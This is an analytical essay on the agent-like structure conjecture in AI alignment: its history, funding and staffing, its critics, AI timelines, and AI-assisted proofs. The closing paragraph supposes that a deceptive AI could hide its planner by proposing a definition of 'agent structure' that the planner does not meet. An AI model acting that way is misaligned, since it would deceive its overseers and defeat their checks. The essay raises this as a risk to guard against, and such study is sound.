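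Wentworth makes a related argument in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Isaac Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together, and the simple law connecting them was the sign that he had the right concepts. Wentworth expects the same of agency, optimization and world models. With the wrong concept, he says, researchers get theorems that need very restrictive assumptions and still conclude little. He was talking about modularity, the division of a system into fairly independent parts, which he thinks nobody yet has the right language to describe. But several existing theorems about agents have the same problem, since they assume near-perfect performance and still don't rule out a lookup table.

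Wentworth also describes learning from theorems that didn't fit a real system. Some theorems in economics imply that a system acts as if it were maximizing a utility function if nobody can extract free money from it. Financial markets nearly meet that condition, so Wentworth asked what a market's utility function was. He found that even an ideal market need not have one. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later 150 of each. The price at which they will then swap one for the other depends on who became richer along the way. If people who like Apple gained the most, Apple's price will be higher. The theorems had assumed that preferences don't depend on how the system reached its current holdings.

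That is good evidence that comparing theory with real systems can improve the concepts, but weaker evidence that they will ever be precise enough for a theorem about structure. Understanding a concept intuitively doesn't guarantee that it can be understood mathematically, although Wentworth says in the interview, "If it's understandable intuitively, it's going to be understandable mathematically." People understand intuitively what a species is, but biologists still have no definition that suits every case.

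A bacterium would be a fair test of any definition. To find sugar, *E. coli* uses receptors on its surface that change the activity of proteins inside the cell. The receptors gradually adapt to a constant concentration, so their signal reflects whether the concentration is rising. The cell keeps swimming if it is, but if the concentration is falling, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists often describe this as keeping a model of the world and making decisions. They know a good deal about the mechanism, but there is no agreed definition for judging whether that description is right.

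### People and money

The research costs little. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the latest annual survey of the field, names eight people under agent foundations and doesn't estimate how many work on it full-time. For other areas, the survey and Shallow Review, the website that carries its data, give these estimates:

| Research area | Full-time equivalents |
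|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (correcting models by adjusting their outputs) | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents that learn) | 3 |
| Agent foundations | no estimate |

These figures are rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), Altair gave a more exact figure for Dovetail's staff, an average of two full-time equivalents over 2024. The AI Safety Camp team that worked on his formalism had six members besides him, who gave it a few hours a week. If they each worked four hours a week for three months, the total was about 300 hours, or less than two months' work for one person.

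The survey gives no budget for agent foundations, and Shallow Review's *Methodology* says that the reviewers don't collate public funding figures. The best available figure comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative science. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists a project led by Alfred Harwood at Dovetail among 15 grants of up to £500,000 each. ARIA doesn't give the amount for each project, but it expected most grants to be smaller than the limit, according to its *‘Mathematics for Safe AI’ funding call*. For comparison, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has announced a total of £27 million for alignment research through its Alignment Project. Even a £500,000 grant to Dovetail would be less than 2% of that.

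ARIA's support is only a mild endorsement of the conjecture. ARIA argues that scientific world models and mathematical proofs may be how to make powerful AI systems behave as intended, which is a much broader claim. Another of its 15 grants goes to Virgo, Biehl and Manuel Baltieri. In the theorem by Virgo and colleagues whose conditions even a doorstop meets, a model is partly an observer's interpretation. ARIA is funding several approaches that may turn out to be incompatible.

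Seven years without a precise conjecture is only weak evidence that the problem is hard, because so few people have worked on it. Moving both of Dovetail's full-time equivalents to iterative alignment would increase the effort there by at most 0.4%. The case for reassigning these mathematicians would be stronger if they were unusually well suited to some other neglected problem.

Altair claims only modest benefits. In his comment on the 2024 survey, he said he hoped Dovetail's work would clarify the nature of the alignment problems the survey listed, so that people could avoid or postpone them, or other research could solve them more effectively. He said the work was not meant to solve most of them.

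### Critics of utility theory

Some critics think alignment theory started from the wrong picture of an agent. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute that expected utility theory is the right standard of rationality for people or for AI. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that using a utility function overlooks the possibility that some values have no common scale.

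Another target is the argument from exploitation. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps would have the original drink and three pence less. According to the usual theorems, an agent that nobody can exploit like this acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. The post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* relays the objection that an agent can avoid exploitation by refusing any trade that would complete such a cycle, given its earlier trades, and so does not need preferences over every possible state of the world.

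The post also describes a chess program that considers only legal moves. It plays far better than any person, but it will never try to hack its way out of the game or insult its opponent.

These objections weaken the agent-like structure conjecture less than they weaken older arguments. Wentworth does not count the exploitation theorems as solutions, because they show only how a system behaves. Altair is looking for a much wider class of structures than ideal utility maximizers, and he suspects that his performance measure could use a ranking of states instead of a utility function. But the conjecture could still end up relying on utility theory through its definition of struct, if the ideal agent that scores 1 turns out to be a utility maximizer.

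A critic can also accept the conjecture but deny that it is alarming. A planner may consider only a narrow range of actions, as the chess program does, and a proof of the conjecture wouldn't show how wide that range is.

The conjecture has come up in this dispute, with three comments in a September 2024 LessWrong discussion, *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, linking to *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. If utility theory can't show that capable systems will be agents in any worrying sense, a theorem about their structure is one of the few other ways to show it.

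### Researchers who prefer experiments

Many researchers would rather study existing models. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes how Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and others apply simple tools to specific safety problems and judge the tools by their performance on test tasks. They hope to quickly produce methods for monitoring and control whose benefits they can measure.

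Skeptics' best argument against a project like Altair's is that feedback comes too slowly. A theorist might spend years on a definition of structure before learning that it matches nothing in a trained network, whereas an interpretability researcher who picks the wrong tool can find out within weeks. Bush and colleagues, for example, found plans in a Sokoban network without needing a theorem first.

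Experiments have hidden assumptions too. Arb Research lists "assume no mesaoptimisers" among the assumptions behind iterative alignment, the largest item in the table above. If that summary is fair, more than 500 people are relying on a claim about internal structure that nobody has established. A proof that capable systems contain planners would make the assumption harder to defend, though it wouldn't show that the planners had the wrong goals.

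Testing definitions early would give theorists some of the same feedback and take far less work than a proof. Researchers already know a good deal about how the Sokoban networks plan, so anyone who proposes a measure of agent structure could calculate it for those networks and for heuristic programs that play the same levels. A measure that gave both the same score would be a poor basis for a theorem.

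### Is there enough time?

Someone might think the research is worthwhile but will finish too late. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked when he posed his question, came to that conclusion in 2024. That January, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. In June, its newsletter reported that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, was leaving to work independently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, had become more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time.

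MIRI's decision is evidence about urgency, not about whether the conjecture is true. Its leaders turned to arguing for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and a halt would give theorists more time. They did not decide that experiments would succeed where theory had failed.

Forecasts of advanced AI made in 2026 differ by decades. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100.

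Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Such AI could come long after AI can do AI research. The institute has also said recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Suppose a useful theorem took ten years and arrived in 2036. On Clark's figures, it would have at most a 40% chance of coming before AI systems build their own successors. The median expert's date for artificial general intelligence is about 14 years after 2036, so on that forecast the theorem would more likely than not come first. Even people who accept Clark's figures have some reason to support a very cheap project that would help only if he is wrong. But they should prefer work that is useful before it is complete, such as a better test of whether two parts of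 a network are separate.

According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has also changed the direction of a larger programme on mathematical guarantees in response to the rapid advance of the most capable systems. The programme now aims to build a broader set of mathematical tools for checking AI and to demonstrate their value in cybersecurity.

### When AI systems help with the proofs

The same advances may shorten the ten years. The Dovetail fellow who extended Touchette and Lloyd's inequality in 2026 reported using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol significantly for the proofs, but not for writing the post. Dovetail's advertisement *Research Fellowship (2026)* says such fellowships last only ten weeks, so a fellow can now produce several pages of careful inequalities in a short placement.

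The fellow's most important step was arguably choosing a statement about how close a policy comes to a goal instead of one about how much entropy it removes. The fellow also says that the technical content of a second theorem, on calculating the best result for a blind policy, is not new, though someone still had to notice that existing mathematics answered the question.

Faster proofs will help less if stating the right theorem is the hard part. If a project spends 40% of its time on definitions and 60% on proofs, making the proofs ten times faster would make the whole project only 2.2 times faster. If definitions take 90% of the time, the same speedup would make the project only about 10% faster. The conjecture is probably closer to the second case, because struct has no definition and so there is nothing yet to prove.

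AI could still speed up the search for definitions indirectly. If Wentworth is right that bad concepts lead to weak theorems, a researcher who can explore a definition's consequences in an afternoon will discard bad definitions sooner. Altair suggests first proving or disproving much simpler versions of the claim, such as "policies that do better than average have a positive quantity of agent-like structure". If AI systems did most of the proofs, a small group could try dozens of definitions of structure on that statement.

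Some of the work on definitions is worth doing before AI systems can take it over. By then, developers may already need to know what is inside those systems. Software can check every step of a formal proof, whoever wrote it, but it can't check that "agent structure" in the theorem means what people care about. A deceptive system could hide its planner by proposing a definition that the planner doesn't meet, and the proof could still be valid. People would need to understand the concept well enough to notice the mismatch.
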